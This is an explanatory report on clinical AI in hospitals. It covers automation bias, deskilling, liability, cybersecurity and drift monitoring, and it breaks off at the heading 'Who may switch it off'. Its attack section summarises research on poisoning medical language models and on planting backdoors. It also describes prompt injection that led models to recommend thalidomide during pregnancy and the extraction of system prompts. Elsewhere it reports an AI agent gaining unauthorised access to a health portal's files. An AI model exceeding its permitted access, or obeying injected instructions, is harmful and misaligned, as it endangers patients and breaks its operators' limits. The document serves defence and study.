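Even the most experienced radiologists put mammograms in the wrong category more than half the time when the AI was wrong. They did not read the same mammograms without AI, so difficult images may have caused some of those errors.

A larger study casts doubt on whether hospitals can predict which radiologists will do worse with AI assistance. Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. None of years of experience, subspecialty or familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would benefit and who would do worse. Requiring a second check only for junior staff could therefore leave many errors uncaught.

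Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about twice as much. The study was small and the cases were fictional, but doctors on a real ward would have more reason to trust the software, because it might have been right for months.

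Showing clinicians the software's reasons does not reliably help them catch its errors. In the Jabbour study, a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and heat maps recovered little of the lost accuracy. Strong and colleagues found 22 experiments in which some styles of explanation added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

### How silence comes to mean "correct"

In all these experiments, the clinician was shown an answer. Much hospital software instead alerts clinicians only when it finds a problem, so they usually see no alert. *When Silence Signals Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026) describes how this could change the way pharmacists check prescriptions. Pharmacists traditionally consider each order in light of the patient's other illnesses and the purpose of the treatment. Some hospitals now use software that sends them risky orders first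 and suppresses alerts it classifies as unimportant. As thousands of orders pass without an alert or apparent harm, pharmacists may come to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that an order is right.

Their editorial has no data of its own, but it draws on an experiment that supports part of the argument. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients. Correct alerts helped the students avoid prescribing errors. But when the software failed to warn of an error, they missed 25% to 33% more errors than when they had no software. They also accepted false alerts more than half the time. Interruptions and harder cases made no difference, which suggests that reducing interruptions would not solve the problem, although students in a simulation may not feel the pressure of a real pharmacy.

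The editorial also warns hospitals not to take fewer alerts or faster work as signs of safety. If a manager raised the alert threshold on the hypothetical sepsis ward, the nurses would be pleased to get fewer alerts, but they would not see the additional septic patients the system missed.

### Skills that clinicians stop using

A reviewer has to be able to do the task without the software. The best-known evidence that this ability can fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025). They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648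 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so the fall may have another cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres did far more colonoscopies after the AI arrived (1,382, including those with AI) and suggested that tired doctors might have found fewer growths. The adenoma rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas, because the doctors were rushed, or because the AI made up for only part of a real loss of skill.

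The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something, since three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without the software. To find out, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare both groups without it more than once to see whether any difference fades.

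In a 2026 survey of doctors by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% used AI professionally and 88% were concerned about loss of skill, particularly among doctors with ten years or less in practice. The survey measured opinion, so it is weak evidence that anyone's skill has declined.

Some people see the same risk as a reason to remove the reviewer. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes an opinion article in *JAMA* arguing that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors working with AI on medical tasks that consist of thinking, partly because AI erodes doctors' skills. Two of its authors, the head of a health AI company and the founder of a venture capital firm, have an obvious interest in that conclusion. In the invented example, even the complacent radiologist finds 3 cancers that the software misses. Removing her would be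 reasonable only if she could do more good with her time than by finding those cancers and dismissing false alarms.

### Ways to make the check work

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians record their own reading before they see the software's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Reading first therefore protects against bad advice but also leads clinicians to reject some good advice. A hospital that has another reader can reduce this problem by sending them the disagreements. Recording a reading first doesn't work for a sepsis alert, since nobody can assess every patient every 15 minutes, but nurses can still do their routine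 bedside checks before looking at the score.

A hospital can measure how often clinicians catch the system's errors by planting some on purpose. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the mammography study by Evans and colleagues shows that a hospital can insert test cases into ordinary work. The hospital would need to mark these cases in a hidden field and withdraw them before they affected anyone's care. If a department plants 50 scans that the software has wrongly called normal and its readers catch 15, they catch about 30% of such errors, give or take about 13 percentage points.

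Planted errors may also keep readers alert, though the evidence is mixed. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some engineering students see a diagnostic aid fail during training and only told others that it could fail. The students who had seen failures later checked the aid more thoroughly than the others, but were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

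Many hospitals already record when clinicians override the software, which makes overrides easy to audit, but a count of overrides does not include the errors clinicians miss. Suppose a silent trial suggested that 50 of every 1,000 outputs would be wrong, and clinicians override 10 of every 1,000. Even if all 10 overrides are right, clinicians have caught at most a fifth of the errors. When the software misses a septic patient, there is usually no alert to override, so an audit also has to include a random sample of patients without an alert. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker made a similar point about X-rays, according to Health Data Management. Having reviewers glance at the image does not show how often they catch serious errors, so the hospital has to decide what they should check and how to audit them.

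The evidence for limiting workload comes mainly from experiments outside medicine, and Lyell and colleagues found that interruptions had no effect. Limiting workload is still worth testing, because hospitals often buy AI to save time. If a department uses all the saved time to read more scans, its radiologists have no more time for the scans the software got wrong. A manager could cap the number of scans per session for a month and see whether radiologists caught more of the planted errors.

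Training alone appears to be a weak safeguard. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. Changing the display may also help. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed 33% of cancers after a false "normal" from the supposed AI. That fell to 21% when the display also outlined suspicious areas, but it was still far above the 3% missed without AI.

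A hospital that can afford only one of these measures should probably plant errors, because without planted errors it can't tell whether any of the other measures works.

### Who answers for a missed error

American courts have settled few of these questions. In October 2026 the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. The AMA also criticizes indemnification clauses, contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's legal costs. Such a clause can leave a hospital paying for a fault in the vendor's software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA considers it unfair to make doctors the last barrier against harm when others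 control much of how the AI is built and used.

Under a separate AMA framework from the same month, for AI that performs clinical functions, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). In the case of the transplant patient with a sepsis score of 6, the nurse had the authority to examine her but had no control over the model, probably did not know that its training data included few such patients, and was short of time. The developer knew what was in the data. The hospital chose the product, the threshold and the number of nurses on the shift. By these criteria, most of the responsibility lies with the developer and the hospital.

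Neither framework binds a court, and the law can conflict with both. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A promise of human review can therefore protect the developer in court even if it does little to protect patients.

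One objection is that a nominal reviewer takes the blame for harm without having the means to prevent it. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, says doctors could become a "liability sink" for systems they barely control or understand, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues point out that, inside hospitals, medication-safety staff also answer for outcomes while vendors and technical staff control the software. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards has issued principles that would make the physician solely liable, according to an AMA representative quoted by Law360. Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, told the same publication that hospitals that buy and introduce AI poorly should bear some of the liability.

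Juries may make the problem worse. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They did so less often when the AI had missed it too. Radiologists who want to avoid losing a lawsuit therefore have reason to agree with the software even when it is wrong, although patients are safest with a radiologist who is willing to disagree. Telling jurors how often the AI made errors reduced the share who ruled against the doctor.

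In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI harms a patient even though they used it as intended. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the protection would also cover doctors who decline to use a tool or follow its advice. Protecting doctors who decline would ease the pressure to agree with the software. Protecting doctors who use it as intended could weaken their reason to check it, depending on whether "as intended" includes a proper check. The AMA has an interest in shielding its members. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, which is also in the hospitals' own interest.

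Dividing responsibility three ways can make it harder for an injured patient to sue. Cohen told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to find out how the software works or to prove that it caused the harm, while the defendants blame each other. Courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the 1987 law that makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence, so a patient harmed by standalone AI generally has to prove that somebody was negligent. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability* cites a World Health Organization survey in which only four countries in the European region had liability standards for AI errors. Pitts and Hennessy (2026) write in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* that California statutes will make hospitals and clinics, along with developers, responsible for how AI performs at the bedside.

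Before anyone is hurt, a hospital can refuse to indemnify the vendor for faults in the software, and write down what a reviewer must check and how many cases one person may review in a shift. It should also keep a record of which version of the software ran, what it showed and when, and whether anyone opened the result. Without that record, an investigator can't tell whether a nurse ignored a warning or never received it.

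## Protecting clinical AI from attack and outage

Clinicians can't check the output of software that is down, and the results of a silent trial no longer apply once someone has tampered with the model or its data. Criminals have repeatedly shut down hospital computer systems, and these shutdowns have harmed patients. The attacks on medical models described below, however, took place in laboratories.

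### What an attacker can reach

| Part of the system | What an attacker could do | Main harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add false or altered examples | Wrong decisions | Laboratory studies |
| The model | Change its learned numbers, or question it until it reveals patients' data | Wrong decisions, privacy breach | Laboratory studies |
| Inputs | Alter an image, or hide instructions in a document | Wrong decisions, privacy breach | Laboratory studies |
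| Patient record system | Steal the records or lock staff out of them | Privacy breach, loss of service | Attacks on hospitals |
| The service the software runs on | Shut it down or overload it | Loss of service | Attacks on hospitals and their suppliers |

A sepsis alert reads blood results from the patient's record, and its model may run on the vendor's servers. An attacker who locks the record system therefore disables the alert too, perhaps without knowing it exists.

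### What happens when a hospital loses its systems

Ransomware locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays the attacker. Nearly 75% of ransomware attacks on American hospitals affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. Attacks on American healthcare organisations between 2016 and 2021 exposed the health information of 42 million patients.

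In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. They describe cancer doctors reconstructing chemotherapy doses from memory and staff missing allergies that would normally appear in the record. They collected 316 reports of harm, but 184 came from Reddit posts, which are much harder to verify than published studies.

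One study cited by the review estimated that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% during ransomware outages. In a hospital where 30 of every 1,000 inpatients normally die, that would mean 10 or 11 more deaths. The same researchers estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 69 to 76 patients covered by Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

Attacks also affect nearby hospitals, which have to take the extra patients. In another study, the share of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near one that had been attacked. The 4.5% could be as few as one patient out of 22, in which case chance could explain part of the fall.

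One of the more rigorous studies in the review found no difference in deaths or length of stay between years with and without an attack. But a comparison of whole years could easily miss the effect of a short outage. If deaths rose by 36% for four weeks, the total for the year would rise by less than 3%.

The WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 English hospitals in 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals had higher mortality scores that year. The main disruption lasted only about a week, so at least part of the difference probably had other causes. For example, hospitals with outdated computers may also have had less money for staff.

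Straw and colleagues think the true harm is greater than the published figures suggest, partly because staff usually report incidents through the computer system that the attack has disabled. But the harms they describe come mostly from losing records, laboratories, imaging and communications, so their evidence doesn't show how much patients would suffer if a hospital lost only its AI.

### Poisoned training data and altered models

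In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. A team led by the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann at NYU Langone, a New York health system, tested this by adding AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a large public collection of training text (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). NYU Langone reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of harmful answers, and that the usual medical benchmarks did not detect the corrupted models.

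At that level, over 7% of answers contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. This figure means little without the error rate of an uncorrupted model. The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a much larger model from Meta, would require 40,000 false articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. But an attacker would also have to get the articles into the developer's training data and past any filters.

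The team built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation, but its value to a hospital would also depend on how many correct answers it blocked.

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model, however large its training set. Many such attacks plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger. Spreading general misinformation is a different task, so the figure of 40,000 articles does not contradict the figure of 100 to 500 examples.

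Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an insider adds 250 altered images to a set of one million, and a radiology model then misses early lung cancers in certain patient groups. A silent trial that measured sensitivity in each group might reveal this, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the trial. The researchers estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, because the errors look like ordinary bias or distribution shift. They call their scenarios projections, "not documented incidents".

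An attacker can also alter a finished model. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* showed that changing 1.1% of a model's weights could plant false medical facts without affecting its performance on other medical tasks. The attacker could then upload the altered model to a public site where hospitals and vendors look for free models. Further training might not repair the model. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main methods of safety training.

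### Hidden instructions and altered images

A language model receives its instructions and any documents as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish between them. If a referral letter contains an instruction to recommend a certain drug, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* explains that an attacker can hide such instructions in invisible characters, in a file's metadata or in an image, so a doctor reading the same letter might see nothing unusual.

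In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each three times per model with hidden instructions and three times without. The models gave the unsafe advice the researchers were looking for in 102 of 108 conversations with hidden instructions and in 4 of 108 without. In some scenarios, the hidden instructions cited invented research to support a dangerous drug.

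The researchers then tried one scenario on three leading models of the time, five times each. A pregnant woman asked for help with nausea, and the hidden text promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. None recommended it without the hidden text.

Five attempts per model are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and companies have since released newer models. The test of leading models also assumed that malicious code was already running in the patient's browser. An attacker with that much control could replace the chatbot's answer on the screen, so prompt injection would add little to the danger. It adds much more when software reads letters, web pages or uploaded files, because the attacker then only has to get the model to read a document. Lee and colleagues did not test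 that route, but Goh and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions in web pages and emails took over applications that read them.

An attacker can also trick a model that reads images into labelling a scan that shows a tumour as "normal". The attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, and each change pushes the model's score towards "normal". This requires access to the image between the scanner and the model. Someone with that access could also swap the scan for another patient's, although a radiologist would be more likely to notice a swap.

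### Recovering patients' data from a model

A model can memorise parts of its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word, including some people's names and contact details. GPT-2 was trained on public web pages, so the study doesn't show how often a medical model would reveal a patient's record. The risk is probably highest for unusual records and for text that appears many times in the training data.

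An attacker can sometimes learn private information without recovering any text. A model is often more confident about cases it was trained on, which can reveal whether a particular person's record was among them. If the model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

Software can also leak information it received after training. Goh and colleagues describe research in which instructions hidden in web pages extracted users' earlier conversations with an AI agent. They recommend keeping each patient's chat history separate, so that an attacker who tricks the chatbot in one session can't reach other patients' histories.

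### How AI adds to the exposure

An AI product usually adds another supplier and more connections to the patient record. A hospital can lose a service when someone attacks a supplier whose computers the hospital doesn't control. In 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood testing for hospitals in London. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death linked to the attack.

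AI agents can also cause a breach without an attacker. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

A fault in a shared model or cloud service can affect many hospitals at once. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one poisoned base model could affect 50 to 200 institutions, because the backdoor could remain after each hospital adapted the model to its own patients. A cloud outage would be simpler and probably more common. When ransomware hits one hospital, ambulances can take patients to its neighbours, but in a cloud outage, neighbours that rely on the same service will have lost it too.

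Staff who have always had the software may also cope less well without it. Straw and colleagues report that junior doctors trained entirely on digital systems struggled to switch to paper.

### What the FDA requires

In December 2022, Congress added cybersecurity requirements to US medical device law in section 524B, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains. They apply to "cyber devices", which broadly means devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A manufacturer applying to sell one must meet requirements meant to give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The manufacturer must also plan how it will find and fix weaknesses after sale, and provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components, including free and off-the-shelf ones.

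The FDA's current guidance on these requirements dates from February 3, 2026, according to the trade magazine 24x7. It replaced a version from June 2025, partly to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, although the law is, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026).

These rules leave two gaps for clinical AI. Manufacturers must show that a device is secure when they apply for FDA review, but software that doesn't need review, which has included many sepsis tools, avoids this check. Abtahi and colleagues also found no specific requirement, as of late 2025, to test AI devices against deliberate attacks such as poisoning. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate protection against poisoned data and altered inputs, but the EU has postponed this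 requirement.

### Preparing for an attack

A hospital should first list every AI product it uses, with its version, base model and supplier, the service it runs on and the systems it connects to. The manufacturer's bill of materials covers only the components inside the product. When a supplier announces a breach, the hospital can use its own list to find the affected wards within minutes.

The next step is to limit what each product can do. A sepsis alert needs to read certain items from the record and write a score, but it doesn't need to change prescriptions. Goh and colleagues give the example of a discharge assistant that drafts medication changes but can't enter them until a clinician approves. This safeguard depends on how well the clinician checks the draft, so the hospital should remove any permission the software doesn't need. Permission limits are probably the best defence against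 prompt injection, because they still work after an attacker has manipulated the model.

A model's hidden instructions should never contain passwords or patient data, because users can get the model to reveal them. In research cited by Goh and colleagues, persistent questioning raised the average rate at which ten models revealed their instructions from 17.7% to 86.2%.

The hospital should also ask where the training data and the base model came from, and who can add or change examples. Building the model in-house doesn't remove the risk of tampering, since an insider can alter local records and the base model may come from outside. Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with those of earlier versions and other vendors' models, and investigating when disagreements cluster in one group of patients. Nobody has tested this defence in a hospital, and ordinary drift could produce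 the same pattern.

Staff need to rehearse working without the software. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital, which its researchers believed was the first such exercise at a large hospital in the country. A ward can run a smaller version by switching off the sepsis alert for a shift, with extra staff on hand, and measuring how many bedside checks nurses complete on time. The exercise should include a night shift and cover the loss of phones and laboratory results as well as the alert. Staff also need paper forms for reporting harm and a printed list of the patients for whom a delay would be most dangerous.

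After an attack, a working login screen doesn't show that the model is safe to use. Before restoring it, the hospital should:

- install a clean copy and compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with one that the vendor supplied separately;
- run the model on a stored set of patients, including some from small groups, and confirm that their scores match those from before the attack;
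- check that blood results and other inputs are reaching the right fields for the right patients;
- replace passwords and access keys, and confirm that the software's permissions haven't changed.

A matching checksum shows that the file is the one the vendor supplied, but that file may already have been compromised. If the attack began with the vendor, the hospital has to restore a version from before the attack or leave the software off.

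Even an intact model may give misleading scores just after an outage. Staff will have written pulses, temperatures and blood results on paper while the systems were down, leaving a gap of hours or days in the electronic record. A sepsis model that fills gaps with normal values could give a low score to a patient who has been getting worse since the outage began. The hospital should hide each patient's scores and continue manual checks until staff have entered enough recent results.

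## Monitoring performance and switching a system off

A model can become less accurate even if nobody attacks it, because diseases, treatments and record-keeping change after it goes live. In an early example cited by Challen and colleagues, models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, produced more false positives as the condition became less common. Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven such models on admissions to American veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models increasingly overestimated the risk, but a hospital that checked only the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, would have missed this because the ranking stayed about as good as at the start.

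Drift can also be sudden. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues describe an example in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert because it kept flagging patients who didn't have bacterial sepsis. Covid-19 had changed who was in the hospital and what a fever was likely to indicate. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43% around the arrival of the first covid-19 patients, although the hospitals had 35% fewer inpatients. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker.

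Staff quickly notice a fault that produces too many alerts. If a fault makes the scores too low, they get fewer alerts and nobody complains. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for measuring distribution shift in health data, calls such faults "silent failures", in which the model keeps producing predictions without warning after the conditions it was built for have changed.

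### What a hospital can watch

| What to watch | Example | Typical delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Share of lactate results that reach the model | Minutes to hours | Results that arrive on time but are wrong |
| Inputs | Patients' ages, spread of white cell counts | Days to weeks | Whether the change affects accuracy |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged, the model's confidence | Days | Confident errors |
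| Accuracy against outcomes | Sensitivity, PPV | Weeks to months | Sepsis that nobody diagnosed |
| Clinician overrides | Share of alerts that staff dismiss | Hours to days | Septic patients who set off no alert |

The checks that give the quickest results are the least informative about patients. A hospital wants to know how accurate an alert is, but it can't measure accuracy until the outcome is clear and someone has recorded it. Even then, the alert may have changed the outcome by prompting treatment. The hospital can count overrides sooner, but a rise in dismissals can mean either that the alert has become worse or that staff have become tired of it.

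A hospital that detects a change also needs to know its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the computer systems that supply the data. If the average lactate result in a sepsis model's inputs falls, the hospital may be treating healthier patients, or a broken connection may be causing the software to fill in normal values. The model may need recalibration if patients are healthier, but a broken connection needs repair, and retraining the model on the faulty data would make matters worse.

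Leest and colleagues showed the consequences of a wrong guess, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. They estimated the model's performance without knowing who had left, then compared the estimates with the true F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Error if the method assumes no change | Error if it assumes the population changed | Error if it assumes the data feed broke |
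|---|---|---|---|
| Customers used the service less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity data went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong or when both things had happened. The researchers therefore want engineers to record what happens to the data at each step on its way to the model, so that they can identify the fault directly. The size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. Losing a whole group of items may hardly matter if the model gives them little weight, while a short delay in one important item can do a lot of damage.

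### Why a change in the inputs is a weak alarm

Software can measure how much the inputs have changed by comparing, for example, this month's patient ages with last year's. The *dashi* software uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 40%, the distance is about 0.19. If the laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, the distance for that test could be close to 1. The distance measures only the change in the inputs, and a large change may leave the model's performance intact while a small one harms it.

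Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested this on a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. The images came from five hospitals. Three used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, and the other two each used a different type. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of those two hospitals and measured how far the inputs and the model's performance differed from the reference.

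| | First outside hospital | Second outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, by one of four measures, as a multiple of ordinary variation | About 130 | About 270 |
| Change in AUROC | Down about 0.25 | Up 0.03 to 0.06 |
| Change in the model's average confidence | Down 0.05 to 0.06 | Up 0.09 to 0.12 |

All four measures detected a large shift at both hospitals, but the model's performance worsened at only one of them, which had the smaller shift on the measure in the table. An alarm based on inputs would have gone off at both, and someone would have spent time looking for a problem at the hospital where performance had not worsened.

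Guan and Zhou propose watching the model's confidence as well, because it needs no information about which patients had cancer. If p is the predicted probability of a tumour, one version of their index is:

confidence = 2 × average of |p − 0.5|

A prediction of 0.5 contributes 0 to the index, and a prediction of 0 or 1 contributes 1. At the first hospital, many predictions moved towards 0.5, and the index fell along with the AUROC.

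This evidence comes from one model at two outside hospitals. The 20 batches from each hospital were repeated samples of the same images, so their agreement adds little. The index is also better suited to this task, in which half the images showed tumours, than to sepsis. A sepsis model that gave every patient a risk of 3% would score 0.94 for confidence but could not tell sick patients from well ones. Similarly, the model that gave the transplant patient a score of 6 was confident and wrong. A fall in confidence is a good reason to investigate, but steady confidence is weak evidence that the model still works.

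### Combining a few true labels with many model-made ones

At some point, then, somebody has to find out which patients really had sepsis. Doctors can't read every record, but another program, such as a language model, can read the notes and guess. Its guesses are cheap but may be systematically wrong. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct for this. In its simplest form, their estimate of the model's error rate is:

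estimated error = A + (B − C)

A is the error rate on unreviewed cases, judged by the program's labels. B and C are error rates on the reviewed cases, with B judged by the doctors' labels and C by the program's. The difference between B and C shows how far the program's labels distort the measured error rate.

In an invented example, a ward has 1,000 encounters in a month, and doctors review 100 of them at random. By the program's labels, the sepsis alert was wrong in 12% of the other 900. Among the 100 reviewed, it was wrong in 18 according to the doctors and 13 according to the program. The estimated error rate is 12% + (18% − 13%), or 17%. If the five records behind that difference are the only ones on which the doctors and the program disagree, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. With the doctors' labels alone it would be about 7.5, and the hospital would need about 250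 reviews to match the smaller margin. A program that often disagreed with the doctors would make the estimate less precise, so the method has a setting that reduces the weight of the program's labels, to zero if necessary.

Zhang and colleagues then calculate a cautious upper limit for the error rate before launch and a cautious lower limit for the average error rate since launch. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. The limits are wider than an ordinary margin of error because they have to hold at every check, however long monitoring continues. If a hospital ran a separate 5% significance test every month on a model that hadn't changed, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With this method, the hospital can keep the chance of ever having one below 5%.

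Zhang and colleagues describe this guarantee as "assumption-free", because it does not depend on the type of shift or on the accuracy of the program's labels. It still has conditions that a hospital could easily break:

- Doctors have to supply some true labels in every period, and those labels have to be right, which a diagnosis copied from the record may not be.
- The reviewed cases have to be a random sample of that period's cases. Reviewing only patients who died or who set off an alert would bias the correction.
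- The cases should be independent of each other, so a patient who comes back three times in a month is a complication.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure a quick response to real drift. The method averages errors over the whole time since launch, so it can react slowly to a late problem. After 11 months at a 10% error rate, a month at 34% raises the average only to 12%. The overall error rate is also a poor measure on a ward where sepsis is rare. If 3.3% of patients have sepsis, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50% raises the overall error rate by only a third of a percentage point. The method does let a hospital weight some errors more heavily, so it could count a missed case as heavily as 19 false alerts.

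The researchers tested the method on image classification, language models and a telecommunications task. How well it works with sepsis records is not yet known, so a hospital should probably run it alongside ordinary reviews for a while.

### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

Even with perfect labels, rare conditions take time to count. The following is an illustrative calculation, not a published result. Suppose an alert caught 60% of septic patients in its silent trial, and the hospital wants to know if this has fallen to 50%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of septic patients it needs is:

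n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 151

The 1.645 corresponds to the one-sided 5% test and the 0.842 to the 80% chance of detection. With 100 encounters a day, 3.3% of them involving sepsis, the hospital needs about 46 days to collect 151 cases. The alert should catch about 91 of them, and the hospital would raise the alarm if it caught 80 or fewer. By then, an alert whose sensitivity had fallen to 50% would have missed about 15 more septic patients than it used to.

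A bigger fall shows up sooner. The hospital needs 38 cases, or about 12 days, to detect a drop to 40%. Detection takes much longer at small hospitals, where silent trials also take longer, and in small groups of patients. If one septic patient in 50 has a transplant, a hospital with 100 encounters a day would need more than six years to detect the same fall among transplant patients.

The calculation takes no account of the margin of error in the trial that produced the 60% figure, so the hospital needs more cases than this. It also has to add the time doctors take to confirm each diagnosis.

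Hospitals therefore can't rely on counting outcomes to stop a sudden failure. If the lactate feed breaks, a check on the feed can reveal it the same day, while the sensitivity figures might not show it for weeks. Only outcomes will reveal slow drift, though, because the feeds may work perfectly throughout. Random reviews of patients who set off no alert are especially useful for small patient groups, since a single well-investigated miss can expose a fault long before the statistics do.

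### Who may switch it off

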